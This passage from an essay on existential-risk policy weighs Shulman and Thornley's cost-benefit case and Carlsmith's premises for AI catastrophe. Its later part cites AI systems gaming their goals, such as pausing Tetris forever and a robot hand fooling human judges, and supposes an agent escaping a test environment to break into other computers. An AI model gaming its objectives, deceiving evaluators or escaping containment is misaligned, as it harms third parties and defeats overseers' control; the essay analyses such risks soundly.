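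If a Pascalian argument is one whose conclusion survives any cut in the probability, this argument is not Pascalian. The precautions would cost more than they were worth if they lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. This dependence on the probability also makes the argument easy to attack, because Shulman and Thornley don't derive their figure of 0.1 points from data. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but a sceptic who thinks 0.05 more likely would reject the whole package, and neither side has much evidence.

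If we leave out AI because we are sceptical about it, Ord's figures still give a risk of about 8% per century, or 0.8% per decade. The precautions would then have to remove about an eighth of the risk, instead of an eighteenth, to achieve the same absolute reduction. They would cost almost as much, since AI accounts for at most about $10 billion of the total.

Shulman and Thornley think governments should not act on the argument from future generations. A government that followed it without limit would tax people heavily to build sealed underground colonies for a minute reduction in risk, and voters would throw it out. Cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending than at present but sets a limit. People who care about the distant future can still object that it gives too little weight to extinction, which would prevent all future lives as well as end the present ones.

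### How a scenario stops being speculative

A catastrophe becomes less speculative when people find a precedent, estimate how often it happens, or understand the mechanism well enough to calculate the risk. For example, physicists calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and astronomers found that asteroids pose a real but small risk.

Smaller events can also justify precautions against an unprecedented one. Shulman and Thornley note that a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century, a risk of 1% a year. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic precautions they recommend cost less than that, so this part of their case doesn't depend on any estimate of how likely an engineered plague is. The same precautions would help against such a plague, though the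 argument doesn't show that one is likely.

The closest equivalents for AI are cases where a system pursued something its makers didn't intend. Shulman and Thornley describe a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, and a simulated robot hand that used the camera angle to fool its human judges. Another system learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game, and kept going right when researchers moved the coin. These failures did little harm because people could shut the systems down or retrain them. An incident where an AI agent escapes a test environment and breaks into another organisation's computers is much closer to what people fear, because it happens outside the laboratory and affects people who never agreed to the test.

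Such incidents support some of Carlsmith's six premises more than others. They are evidence that AI systems can carry out plans in the real world, that companies will run such systems despite the risks, and that it is hard to build them to stay within their limits. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems will seek power, since an agent that broke into the wrong computer while trying to complete a hacking test may have had no aim beyond the test. They provide almost no evidence about whether the damage will exceed a trillion dollars, whether it will grow until humanity has lost control, or whether that loss will be permanent.

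Carlsmith's third premise is about how hard it is to avoid unintended power-seeking. Suppose an incident is twice as likely if that premise is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the incident raises the premise's probability from 40% to 57%. If the probabilities of the other premises stay the same, the probability of catastrophe rises from 5% to about 7%. A sceptic who would have expected such accidents even from systems that are easy to correct has less reason to change their estimate, because they think the incident is nearly as likely whether or not the premise is true.

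The others may change. If people noticed the intrusion within hours and stopped it, that is some evidence that they would also stop a larger one. If they found out only because the victim complained, that is evidence that their monitoring is poor. An alarming incident could also lead governments to act before a worse one, which would make a catastrophe less likely.

A developer's report is more useful if it gives the number of test runs as well as the number of failures. Ten break-ins could have occurred in a hundred runs or in ten million. With both numbers, researchers can estimate how often these small failures happen and whether new safeguards make them rarer. They still have no data on how often a small failure would lead to the loss of human control, so that part of the scenario remains speculative.
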